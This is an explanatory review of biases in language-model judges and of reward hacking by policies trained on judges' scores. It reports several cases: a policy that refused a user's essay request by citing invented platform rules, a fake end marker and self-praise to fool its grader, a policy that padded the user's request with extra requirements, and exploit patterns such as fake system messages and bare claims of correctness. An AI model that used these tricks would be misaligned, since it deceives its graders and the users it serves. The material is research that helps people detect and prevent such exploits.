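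The order of the answers still affects model graders' verdicts, though their preference for one position may have weakened. In 2023, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* reported strong position bias in every judge it tested, and most of them favoured the first answer. Soumik put identical answers in both positions, measured a bias of at most 0.04 for all five judges, and concluded that the problem had become negligible. But identical answers are an easy test, because the 2023 judges also declared ties between them and were still swayed by order when the answers differed. When Yin and colleagues swapped the order of 500 pairs of real answers, Claude Opus 4.6 changed its verdict 13% of the time, Gemma 4 16% and GPT-OSS-120B 20%.

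The usual correction for position bias is to ask the judge twice, reversing the order of the answers, and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. On 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, this raised the five judges' agreement with human labels by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points. On LLMBar, a set of pairs built to mislead judges, it lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 11.1 points. The difference is largely due to ties. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, but every LLMBar pair has a better answer, so Soumik's scoring counts a tie there as an error. Without the correction, a judge whose verdict changes with the order would be right about half the time by chance. A tie may still be better for training, since it doesn't push the policy toward either answer.

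### Length

Length bias, or verbosity bias, is harder to isolate because longer answers are often better. Soumik had a model elaborate on short answers without adding new facts, which lengthened them from 64 words to 178 on average. The table shows each judge's preference for the longer text, as well as layout results, which the next part explains.

| Judge | Length bias | Style bias | Chose the formatted answer, 30 pairs (%) |
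|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 | 83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 | 73 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 | 53 |
| Two people | | | 57 |

Three judges favoured longer answers, GPT-4o was close to neutral and Claude leaned towards shorter ones. Claude's −0.12 is a net difference of six out of 50 pairs, so the evidence that it prefers brevity is tentative. In 16 of the pairs, the answer meant to be expanded came out shorter than the original, and Soumik scored these by actual length.

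A second test used 25 complete answers and copies cut to about 40% of their length. All five judges picked the complete version at least 88% of the time. Claude and GPT-4o recognised missing content without rewarding padding, which is reassuring. The test is weak evidence about the other three, because a judge that always picked the longer text would get a perfect score.

None of Soumik's corrections reduced length bias across all the judges. Asking for more elaborate reasoning moved GPT-4o's length bias from −0.04 to +0.26. Yin and colleagues had more success on arithmetic problems. Gemma 4 chose the right answer over a longer wrong one 76% of the time at first and 92% of the time after reviewing its verdict. Warning it in advance didn't help. Developers can also avoid the problem by comparing answers of similar length, as Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did when they chose DPO pairs for factuality.

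### Layout

Style bias is a preference for a certain way of writing or formatting text. Soumik tested one form of it by showing judges the same content as plain prose and as markdown with headings, bullet points and bold type. The judges saw each pair in both orders. Style bias ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, compared with 0.04 for position bias, and it exceeded length bias for every judge except Llama.

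Markdown may be easier to read, which would make preferring it reasonable. To check this, Soumik and a volunteer picked the version they would rather read in 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while four of the judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The two people agreed on only 53% of pairs, about as often as chance, so the choice seems to be a matter of taste. Even with only two readers and a margin of error of about 13 points, their 57% is well below the rates for the Gemini models. The bias was strongest for mathematics and factual questions, and weak or absent for most judges in creative writing, so some of it may reflect a real advantage of lists and headings in technical answers.

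Layout seems to matter much less when one answer is wrong. Yin and colleagues gave wrong mathematical answers professional formatting and left the right ones plain, and their three judges still chose the right answer 91% to 98% of the time. Plausibly, layout decides between answers of similar quality. Training with GRPO often involves ranking such answers, so a high score on this test doesn't show that a judge is safe to train on.

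The surest correction, which Soumik recommends, is to strip or standardise the formatting before the judge sees the answers. Having the judge reason step by step reduced the bias somewhat, from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. Self-debiasing raised all three judges' accuracy on Yin and colleagues' formatting test, and Gemma 4 gained the most, rising from 91% to 96%.

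### Whether the corrections make verdicts more accurate

Soumik compared nine strategies, including the plain prompt, running one model three times, using judges from different companies and supplying a reference answer. The table shows percentage agreement with human labels on MT-Bench for the main strategies. The combined strategy asks for both rubric scores and reasoning, and does so in both orders.

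| Judge | Plain prompt | Swapped order | Rubric | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 66.0 | 66.2 | 65.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 65.5 | 65.5 | 71.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 60.0 | 65.2 | 69.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 67.2 | 66.0 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 64.0 | 65.4 | 65.7 |

The table contains 20 comparisons with the plain prompt, enough that a few will look significant by chance. Soumik therefore applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. The combined strategy's gains for Claude (11.5 points) and Flash (7.5) remain significant. The paper reports three significant results in some places and two in others, and the disputed one is Claude's 7.3-point gain from reasoning. As the third-strongest result, it needs a p-value below about 0.0028.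 It meets that threshold in a regression that covers all the strategies together (p = 0.0009) but not in a direct comparison with the plain prompt (p = 0.004). No strategy made a significant difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o.

Soumik's main claim is that the cheap Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the combined strategy, outperforms more expensive judges. Its lead over Claude with the same strategy is 1.5 points, or six of 400 comparisons, so it would be safer to say that Flash matches them at a fifteenth of the price.

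Bias can increase even when agreement improves. The combined strategy gave Claude its largest gain in agreement, but it also raised Claude's style bias from 0.68 to 0.73 and moved its length bias from −0.12 to +0.14. A developer who wants to remove a particular bias has to measure it before and after the correction.

### Confident tone and invented authority

Judges can also favour an answer because it sounds confident. Yin and colleagues took questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and had a model rewrite the wrong answers to sound assertive ("It is definitively established that...") and the right ones to sound hesitant. Claude Opus 4.6 still picked the right answer 99% of the time, and the other two models about 93%. Accuracy was lower, at 79% to 86%, on a related test in which one answer had a more positive tone. None of the seven tests covers an answer that openly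 praises itself.

Invented citations lowered the graders' accuracy far more. In this test, the wrong answers cited made-up studies and institutions, while the right ones had no such support. The table gives accuracy in percent, and guessing would score 50.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Warning | Self-debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8 | 90.6 | 84.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.2 | 82.8 | 82.4 |
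| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0 | 74.8 | 65.6 |

Gemma 4 did no better than chance. Ignorance of the subject can't explain much of this, because the model scored 93% on the test of confident tone, which uses the same collection of questions.

The warning worked better than the review. Claude got 106 of the 500 pairs wrong at first. The warning fixed 62 of them, and the review fixed 28. In the review, Claude typically recognised that the citation was fabricated and the claim false, but still judged its verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

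The warning may be less effective than it looks, however. The citation always belongs to the wrong answer, so a judge that penalized every citation would score 100%. A fairer test would include right answers with genuine sources. The warning also requires the developer to know which bias to expect. When Claude reviewed its verdicts for "any systematic bias", without being told which one, its accuracy rose only to 80.8%.

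### A judge's preference for its own answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs more than their quality justifies. It is hard to measure because a judge that picks its own answer may have written the better one. The 2023 MT-Bench study faced this difficulty. Some judges favoured their own answers more than human raters did, but they also favoured certain other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself.

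Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to separate quality from favouritism for 20 models:

1. Each model answers the same 100 prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score every answer from 0 to 10, and the average counts as its quality.
2. Two answers to a prompt count as equal if their scores differ by at most 0.25.
3. Each model compares its own answers with equal ones from other models, in both orders. A choice counts only if the model picks the same answer both times.
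4. Each model also compares equal answers that other models wrote. One answer in each pair is the designated target, and the rate at which the judge picks it both times is the baseline.
5. The bias is the rate at which the model picks its own answer, minus the baseline.

Of 20 models, eight significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly disfavoured them, and three showed no significant bias. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest bias, 0.307, because it picked its own answer in 74.1% of comparisons, above its baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, −0.229, because it picked its own answer in only 19.3%, below its baseline of 42.2%.

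Some of these models are poor judges in general. When Yang and colleagues gave them pairs of answers whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points, seven picked the better answer less than 80% of the time, and a few did little better than guessing. Of the other 13, six favoured their own answers by more than 0.08, four disfavoured them by more than 0.08, and three fell in between.

Yang and colleagues found no clear linear relationship between the quality of a model's answers and its self-preference, and strong models appear at both ends of the self-preference scale. These data support the claim the study became known for, that smarter judges are not fairer, but not the further claim that greater capability "can worsen" the bias. *When AI Grades AI* (Tech Times, 2026) makes both claims.

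GPT-5's and Gemini's scores differed by more than 0.25 on over half of the answers, so a gap of 0.25 between two answers' average scores is too fine a threshold to establish that the answers are equal. Three human experts agreed with the equal-or-unequal labels in 79.8% of cases chosen to be hard. The baseline is also weaker than it sounds. Since the target is arbitrary, the baseline is roughly half the share of pairs on which the judge chooses consistently. It corrects for verdicts that flip with the order of the answers, but not for a preference for bullet points in a judge that also writes them. Such a judge would favour its own answers without recognising them. The breakdown by task type also needs caution, because one Qwen3 model scores between 0.34 and 0.54 on the three types that make up 86% of the prompts, which is hard to reconcile with its overall score of 0.124.

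To reduce self-preference, Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, with the majority deciding. Self-preference fell by an average of 31.5% across the four models they tried, though much of that average came from LongCat's 69.9% drop. Asking for reasoning before the verdict sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

### Studies that find less favouritism

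Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison. Ten current models each repeatedly chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then rated their own and one another's selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made them. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores, but selections that a model rated highly often scored well with the other models too. After the researchers adjusted for this and for each judge's strictness, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score, the models' preference for their own selections was 0.003 points.

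The judges then saw labels saying who had made each selection, some of them false. The same selection scored about 0.43 points higher when labeled "your own selection" than when attributed to "another language model". All ten judges showed this bias, whoever had really made the selection. On research proposals, labeling the work as the judge's own raised overall scores by 0.2 on a ten-point scale but slightly lowered scores for feasibility. Leaving authorship out of the prompt is an easy correction, but it isn't fully possible in methods like Self-Refine, where a model reviews what it knows to be its own draft.

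The blind result applies less widely because a list of ready-made story elements contains no prose. If self-preference comes from a judge favoring its own writing style, this experiment removed the cause. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which used written medical answers, all eight judges ranked their own answers higher than outside judges ranked the same answers, and seven still did so without a rubric. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced the effect by only about 8%. Other models from the judge's family gained about as much as the judge itself, which suggests a shared standard for good answers more than self-recognition. For example, a model whose standard includes mentioning a side effect will tend to mention it in its own replies and rank other replies that do so higher.

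Researchers have also suggested that models prefer their own text because it is familiar, in that it consists of words to which they assign high probability. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) therefore records the probability each judge assigns to each answer, to see how much of the preference for related models this explains. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tries to reduce self-preference by changing the style of the responses and the data used in later training. Whatever the cause, the simplest precaution is to use a judge from a different model family.

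### Problems the judge cannot solve

Some apparent self-preference comes from a judge's inability to solve the problem. A judge that can solve it can compare each answer with its own solution, but one that can't has to rely on surface features or a wrong solution. A judge that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia will approve "Sydney" from any author, and the answer it approves will often be its own. A commenter on *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that judging an answer implicitly means answering the question again, so two copies of one model tend to approve each other's mistakes.

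Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this explanation on questions that the judge had got wrong. They measured how much probability the judge gave to its own wrong answer over a better one, then replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question:

self-preference = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer)

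On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.5%, only 0.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers 65.4%, which was 23.3 points more than it gave other models'. Across the experiments, this comparison removed 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. About half of the results stayed significant, and the larger models often kept more of the bias. The judges were also about as uncertain when grading other models' wrong answers as when grading their own.

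These are mostly models from 2024. The 89.6% applies only to questions the judge failed, so it doesn't mean that nine-tenths of all self-preference is an illusion. The distinction matters more for diagnosis than for training. Llama 3.1 8B shows almost no favouritism but gives more than a third of its vote to a wrong answer. Hiding the author's name won't fix that, and Roytburg and colleagues got inconsistent results when they had judges reason first. A stronger judge or a trustworthy reference answer addresses the cause.

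### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model that learned from it. Developers often train a smaller model on answers written by a larger one. If the larger model or a related one then acts as the judge, it may reward habits the smaller model learned from those answers. *Preference Leakage* (2025) names this problem and treats it as a form of contamination. The judge and the model that wrote the training data may be the same model, one may be derived from the other, or both may belong to one family.

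To test for leakage, the researchers had three strong models answer the same prompts and trained separate students on each model's answers. The students started from versions without instruction training, so they had not already learned another model's habits. The strong models then judged the students. Suppose student A beats student B in 60% of comparisons when A's teacher is the judge, but in only 45% when B's teacher is. The students' answers are the same in both cases, so the 15-point gap comes from the judges. The study's leakage score summarises how far each judge favours its own student.

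Leakage can affect corrective training whenever related models supply both the examples and the grades. Developers can choose a judge unrelated to the source of the data only if they know the source, and Tech Times points out that most AI companies don't disclose what they train on.

### Why a panel keeps the errors its members share

A panel of judges is a common response to all these biases. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google recommends judging each output with at least two different models, and assigning each criterion to a separate judge so that polished formatting doesn't raise the accuracy score.

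Majority voting works well against independent errors. If three judges are each wrong 20% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time. Voting can even amplify a shared preference. If three judges each pick the formatted answer 80% of the time, and otherwise vote independently, the majority will pick it 89.6% of the time.

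*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) argues that using panels, swapping the presentation order and reporting how well judges agree all reduce the variation among judges but leave their shared biases in place. In its data, the judges' ratings of a model's verbosity had a correlation of 0.87 with the length of its answers, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. Adding more such judges would make the average rating more stable without bringing it closer to what people mean by "verbose".

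A panel can therefore help with self-preference, where each member favours a different author, and with length if some members like long answers and others like short ones. It helps much less with layout, because four of Soumik's five judges, from three companies, strongly preferred markdown. To find a shared bias, a developer has to compare the panel's verdicts with human ratings or with pairs whose correct verdict is known.

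## How do models learn to exploit a grader?

Testing a judge on pairs of answers can show that it favours padding or bold type, but not whether a policy trained on its scores will learn to use them. Some flaws never affect training, while others dominate it within a hundred steps.

### Why bias is often easier to raise than quality

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, treat a judge's score as a sum of three parts:

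score = quality + bias + noise

A judge's score is the sum of the quality the developer wants, the bias the judge adds for features such as length or layout, and noise that varies randomly between gradings. Noise mostly just slows training. Training uses only the total score, so it raises quality or bias, whichever is easier to raise.

Suppose a judge adds 0.2 to the score of any reply that ends by declaring itself complete. One reply to the question about alcohol and medicine is clear and plain, with a quality of 0.6. Another is vaguer, with a quality of 0.5, but it ends by declaring itself complete and so scores 0.7. GRPO then favours the vaguer reply. The policy might have to learn some pharmacology to gain the same 0.2 through quality, but it can gain it through the bias by adding one sentence. In these terms, reward hacking means the average bias keeps rising while the average quality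 stays level or falls.

A rewarded habit spreads slowly at first, because training can only reinforce what the policy already writes. Suppose the habit appears in 1% of answers and each update multiplies its odds by 1.05. It will appear in 10% of answers after 50 updates, 57% after 100 and 94% after 150. If it starts in 0.01% of answers, it needs about 144 updates to reach 10%. Real updates vary in size, but this simple model shows how a training curve can stay flat for hundreds of steps and then jump.

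### Comparing the training reward with a second grader

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton made an early systematic measurement of how a training reward diverges from a second grader's scores. They treated one grader as the gold standard, trained reward models on its verdicts, and optimised policies against those models. The reward models' scores kept rising, while the gold-standard score eventually fell. Adding a drift penalty did not measurably improve the gold-standard score. The design avoids arguments about what quality is, because the reward models' only task was to imitate the gold standard.

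Liu and colleagues used the same design for language-model judges. Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, which had also supplied the training data for the smaller Qwen3 judges. They trained three policies of four to eight billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps and had gpt-oss-120b grade the results on 1,000 other prompts.

Policies exploited every judge that gave its score without reasoning first, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Most policies reached the maximum score of 9 from the judge used in training, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. With larger judges, the gpt-oss-120b scores peaked higher and fell later. The researchers tried four strengths of the drift penalty with the 14-billion-parameter judge, from 0.001 to 0.1, and none prevented the exploitation.

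### Reasoning judges and the answers that pleased them

The results looked very different when the training judge reasoned before scoring. With reasoning judges of four and eight billion parameters, the policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b rose along with the training reward. They rose slowly until somewhere between step 700 and step 1,000, and then quickly. (A judge of 1.7 billion parameters was too small for this. Its policies still got worse, though less severely than with its non-reasoning version.)

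The table shows which features of the judge mattered. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha with gpt-oss-120b, multiplied by 100.

| Judge used in training | Agreement | Policy's score from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Fell |
| 8B, copied reasoning, about 43 tokens | 79.9 | Fell |
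| 8B, copied reasoning, about 200 tokens | 86.0 | Better, but mixed |
| 8B, copied reasoning, about 980 tokens | 89.3 | Rose to near the top |
| 4B, copied reasoning, high effort | 85.9 | Rose to near the top |

The 14-billion-parameter judge had the highest agreement in the table when it used rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b, but policies still exploited it. The four-billion-parameter judge had the second-lowest agreement, and gpt-oss-120b rated the policies trained with it very highly. The successful judges differed from the others in combining long reasoning with distillation, in which they learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores. Policies also exploited reasoning judges that had only practised giving the right score.

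Liu and colleagues read the successful policies' answers and found them deceptive. One user asked for an essay of at least 350 words on which personal habits to change. The policy, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, refused and claimed that the platform's rules prohibited such writing. It then wrote a false marker for the end of its answer, followed by a note praising the refusal and an invented set of rules that banned exactly this request. In its reasoning, gpt-oss-120b accepted the invented rules and found no sign of manipulation, and it gave the refusal a 9. The policy used this strategy consistently in the 100 examples the researchers inspected.

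The judge already had instructions to look for answers crafted to win a high score and to give those answers very low ratings. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times to target this exact pattern, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

The deception also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard-V2 is a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. On creative writing, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, beating Gemini 2.0 Flash in about nine out of ten comparisons. This was just above DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). On the benchmark's harder technical prompts, it scored only 39.1%. The policies trained from the two Qwen models did not do as well on the benchmark, so the 89.6% is not typical.

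A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts. Besides using false endings and self-praise, it extended the user's request with requirements that its own answer already met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's real requirements and marked down the opponent's answer for missing them.

Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the stronger judge's reasoning makes a small judge more effective, and it does by the measure they set at the start. But a small judge that closely imitates gpt-oss-120b probably also learns to make the same errors, so an answer that fools one will often fool the other, and the held-out score then rises because of the exploit. A held-out judge is a useful check only to the extent that its errors differ from those of the training judge. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both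 come from OpenAI and may make similar errors, so these results don't show whether another company's judge would have detected the deception. Both judges date from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to fool in this way.

### Kinds of exploit

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, sort exploits by what the policy takes advantage of:

- **Surface features:** The policy adds length, flattery or formatting that tends to earn higher scores.
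- **Unchecked reasoning:** The policy guesses an answer and makes up an argument for it, because the grader looks only at the answer.
- **The judge:** The policy writes text meant to change the verdict, such as a false claim about the rules.
- **The surroundings:** A policy with access to tools rewrites the tests or alters the logs that the grader relies on.

According to the survey, policies move down this list as they become more capable. Liu and colleagues' results fit that account poorly, because an eight-billion-parameter model from 2024 learned to manipulate two much stronger judges. Training time and the judge's weaknesses may matter as much as the policy's ability.

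### Predicting which flaw a policy will find

A judge may have a dozen flaws, and a developer would like to know which one to worry about. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose a simple measure that they can calculate before training. A policy can only learn an exploit that it sometimes writes and that the judge sometimes accepts, so they multiply the two rates:

exposure = share of answers that show the pattern × share of those that the judge wrongly accepts

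Multiplying this by the number of answers in a training step gives the expected number of undeserved rewards per step. Their experiments used 256 answers per step (32 problems with eight answers each). Take two patterns with invented rates:

| Pattern | Share of answers | Wrongly accepted | Rewarded per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bare claim that the answer is correct | 4% | 50% | 5.1 |
| An opening phrase with no solution | 1% | 90% | 2.3 |

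An audit of the judge alone would single out the second pattern, because the judge accepts it more often, but comparing exposure would single out the first, because it collects rewards more than twice as fast. The timing formula that Lyu and colleagues fitted to their results predicts that exploitation would start at about step 52 for the first pattern and step 119 for the second, if each were the only one.

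They tested the idea on 14 patterns, most of them from Huang and colleagues' attacks on mathematical checkers. The patterns include stray punctuation, random characters, unsupported claims of correctness and fake system messages. For each of seven judges, they measured how often it accepted a typical example of each pattern on 471 mathematics problems. The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They used a rule-based checker, hidden from the policy, to record which answers were actually correct.

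On its own, this small policy produced only 19 responses that matched any of the patterns, out of 174,760 sampled, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with exploits. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. The researchers rotated these percentages among the patterns between runs so that a pattern's frequency did not depend on how readily a judge accepted it.

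Policies exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. A run counted as exploited if accepted wrong answers of one kind rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations. In all 12, the first pattern to be exploited was the one with the highest exposure, which is the judge's acceptance rate for a pattern multiplied by how frequently the policy produces it. That pattern had the highest acceptance rate in six runs and the highest frequency in two. In five runs, it had neither.

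Exposure has a smaller advantage over auditing the judge alone when the goal is to predict which patterns a policy will exploit at all. Given one pattern that a policy exploited and one that it did not, exposure ranked the exploited one higher 97.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the judge's acceptance rate. A developer who can test only the judge would therefore still learn a lot about which patterns a policy is likely to exploit, but not which it will exploit first.

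Exposure also does little to predict what happens after the first exploit takes hold. In several runs, a second pattern that the judge accepted more often replaced the first, in one case only ten steps later. Once most answers in a group contain the first exploit, the average reward is high, and only a pattern that the judge accepts even more often can beat that average. When the researchers repeated two runs with a rule that rejected the original winning pattern, another pattern took over, and exploitation began only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other.

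### Why hard problems make exploitation more likely

Exploitation occurred only in runs that used hard problems, which the untrained policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. It occurred in 12 of the 21 runs that combined hard problems with planted exploits, and in none of the 12 that used easy problems, which the policy had solved five to seven times in eight. The judges accepted 14.7% of the exploits in both groups, so they weren't more lenient on hard problems.

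The difference arises because GRPO scores each answer relative to the average. On hard problems, the vulnerable judges accepted about 19% to 23% of all answers early in training, so an accepted exploit received an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems, they accepted 61% to 67%, and the advantage was only 0.7 to 0.8. An exploit that a judge accepts half the time therefore does better than average on hard problems but worse than average on easy ones, where training will discourage it. The two sets of problems also had different mixes of sources, which may explain part of the gap.

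### A more accurate judge that policies exploited more

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small reasoning model to check answers, which made it more accurate but also led a policy to exploit it. Lyu and colleagues compared this checker with the model it came from, using the same starting policies. With correct and wrong answers weighted equally, the fine-tuned checker was right on 97.9% of the policy's ordinary answers and the original on 93.3%. Yet on hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned checker in all three runs and the original in one.

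The explanation is that the fine-tuned checker often accepted empty answers, which ordinary accuracy tests rarely include. It accepted a single punctuation mark as the solution to 63% of the problems, compared with 13% for the original checker. It accepted an opening phrase with no solution for 61%, compared with 37% for the original. A judge can become better at comparing real answers while becoming worse at rejecting empty ones, and that weakness is enough for a policy to exploit.

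Newer judges are not reliably harder to exploit. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted the lone punctuation mark on 84.7% of problems when it graded without reasoning. The later Qwen3.8-27B accepted each pattern on at most 1.5% of problems, and the researchers left it out of the training experiments because its flaws were too rare to exploit.

### What planting exploits can and can't show

The main weakness of the evidence for exposure is that Lyu and colleagues planted exploits in the fine-tuning data. In most runs, exploits replaced about a quarter of the examples, far more than ordinary data would contain. They addressed this with six further runs in which only two patterns made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They used exposure to predict the first exploit, recorded their predictions before training, and were correct every time. But in the three main runs with nothing planted, the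 policy found no exploit in 300 steps.

The experiments therefore show which of several available exploits a policy will learn first, but not how a policy first comes to write one. All the runs also used one small model, mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and a list of known patterns. Researchers can't calculate exposure for an exploit they haven't thought of, and nobody would have put an invented platform rule on that list before Liu and colleagues' policy wrote one.

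### Biases added to a judge on purpose

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by planting the flaw in the judge instead of the policy, because the policy then has to find the exploit itself. Wang, Hao and colleagues built a test environment called CHERRL that works this way. One judge scores an answer's quality from 0 to 1, and a second adds 0.5 if the answer has one chosen feature. The policy trains on the total, while the researchers record the two scores separately to see when they diverge.

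They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on general instructions with detailed requirements (VerInstruct) and on medical conversations (HealthBench). They considered exploitation to have started when the bonus made up a substantial part of the average reward and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring answers. The table gives the step at which this happened.

| Feature that earned the bonus | VerInstruct | HealthBench |
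|---|---|---|
| Particular words or phrases | 116 | 91 |
| A warm or polite closing | Never | 68 |
| A fixed three-part layout | 301 | Never |
| Praise of its own answer | 478 | 460 |

These steps are approximate. The researchers tried 12 combinations of thresholds and reported the most common result. For the three-part layout, the results ranged from 301 to 443.

Exploitation never appeared in two of the eight settings, although the bonus was just as large there. The researchers suggest that warm closings are rare in replies to formal instructions, and rigid layouts are rare in medical advice, so the policy seldom or never produced them. This fits the idea of exposure, since a flaw that the judge always rewards is harmless as long as the policy doesn't write the answer that triggers it. The researchers did not train for longer to see whether the policy would eventually have found these features.

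Among the other six settings, the policy began exploiting a feature sooner when the feature was already more strongly associated with good answers. The researchers measured this association over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio, which compares the odds of finding the feature in successful and unsuccessful answers. A ratio above 1 means that the feature is more common in successful answers. On HealthBench, the ratio was 1.02 for warm closings, 0.91 for the chosen phrases and 0.57 for self-praise, and the policy exploited them in that order. The order also matched on VerInstruct. A plausible explanation is that training for quality first spreads a feature that accompanies good answers, and the bonus then becomes the main reason it spreads.

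With three exploited settings per task, however, the orders would match by chance in both tasks about once in 36 times. The pattern also doesn't hold across tasks. The chosen words on VerInstruct had the highest ratio, 1.09, but exploitation started later on that task than in two of the HealthBench settings. How often the policy wrote each feature at the start might explain the timing as well or better.

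Most features spread quickly once the model discovered them, but the three-part layout took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30% of answers, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1. When the researchers asked for this layout directly, Qwen3-4B produced it only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A larger bonus did make exploitation start earlier. For the chosen phrases on HealthBench, it began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3 and at step 70 with a bonus of 1.

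How much a bonus harmed the policy depended on the feature it rewarded. Training without a bonus raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. A bonus for warm closings removed nearly all of that improvement, leaving the score at 43.2, and a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1, well below the starting score. The self-praise bonus also did the most damage to instruction-following, where the model scored 23.7, compared with 33.3 after training without a bonus. Yet the same model scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, slightly higher than the 8.5 of the model trained without a bonus. As in Liu and colleagues' experiments, a benchmark graded by a language model did not reveal the problem.

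CHERRL makes exploitation unusually easy to see. Real biases rarely change a score by as much as half the quality scale, and they overlap instead of appearing one at a time. The quality judge is also a language model (Qwen3.5-27B), so its scores have their own biases. Two of the researchers graded a sample of answers by hand, and their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a 0-to-1 scale.

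### An accidental case

A bias that nobody planted caused a similar jump in another project. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Jinyan Su, 2026) describes 16 runs that paired four models with four mixtures of rewards to teach the models when to decline a question. In one run, Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference and gave a reward of 1 if it judged the answer correct.

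Little changed for about 400 steps. Then the judged accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions not used in training, rose from about 5% to about 95% within a few hundred steps. None of the other 15 runs did this. GPT-4o graded the answers in both training and SimpleQA, so a trick that worked in training also worked in the evaluation.

Jinyan Su checked whether the answers contained the reference answer or its main words. The table covers a fixed set of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training.

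| Model | Judged correct (%) | Contains the reference answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| After training on HotpotQA | 31.3 | 6.7 |

The model had learned nothing useful for these questions. The judge's approval rate in this table is far below the 95% on the training curve, and the post doesn't explain the difference. Random error by the judge can't account for the inflated score, because five gradings of the same answers all gave between 32% and 34%.

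The presentation had changed. The answers had become longer, with headings, bold type and bullet points, and on HotpotQA 55% of them included an invented section of background information. To test whether this explained the scores, Jinyan Su had GPT-4o reformat several models' answers in a similar style without changing what they said. The untrained model's judged accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. When GPT-5 did the reformatting, it rose to 20%, while the exploiting model's score barely changed (from 31.3% to 30%), presumably because its style already suited the judge. With GPT-4o, however, the exploiting model also gained ten points. GPT-4o and GPT-5 know more facts than Qwen3-4B and may have corrected some answers despite their instructions, so the test supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

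The judge in this case, GPT-4o, had shown the weakest preference for formatted text of the five judges in Soumik's tests. Training can find weaknesses that a fixed test misses, because it tries thousands of variations instead of one style chosen by a researcher, and keeps those the judge rewards. The invented background may also have influenced GPT-4o more than the layout did.

Jinyan Su later replaced the judge's long instructions with a five-line prompt and has not seen the exploit again. But the exploit had appeared in only one of 16 runs with the old prompt, so its absence is weak evidence that the new prompt is safer.

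## When a rubric score rises, has the answer improved?

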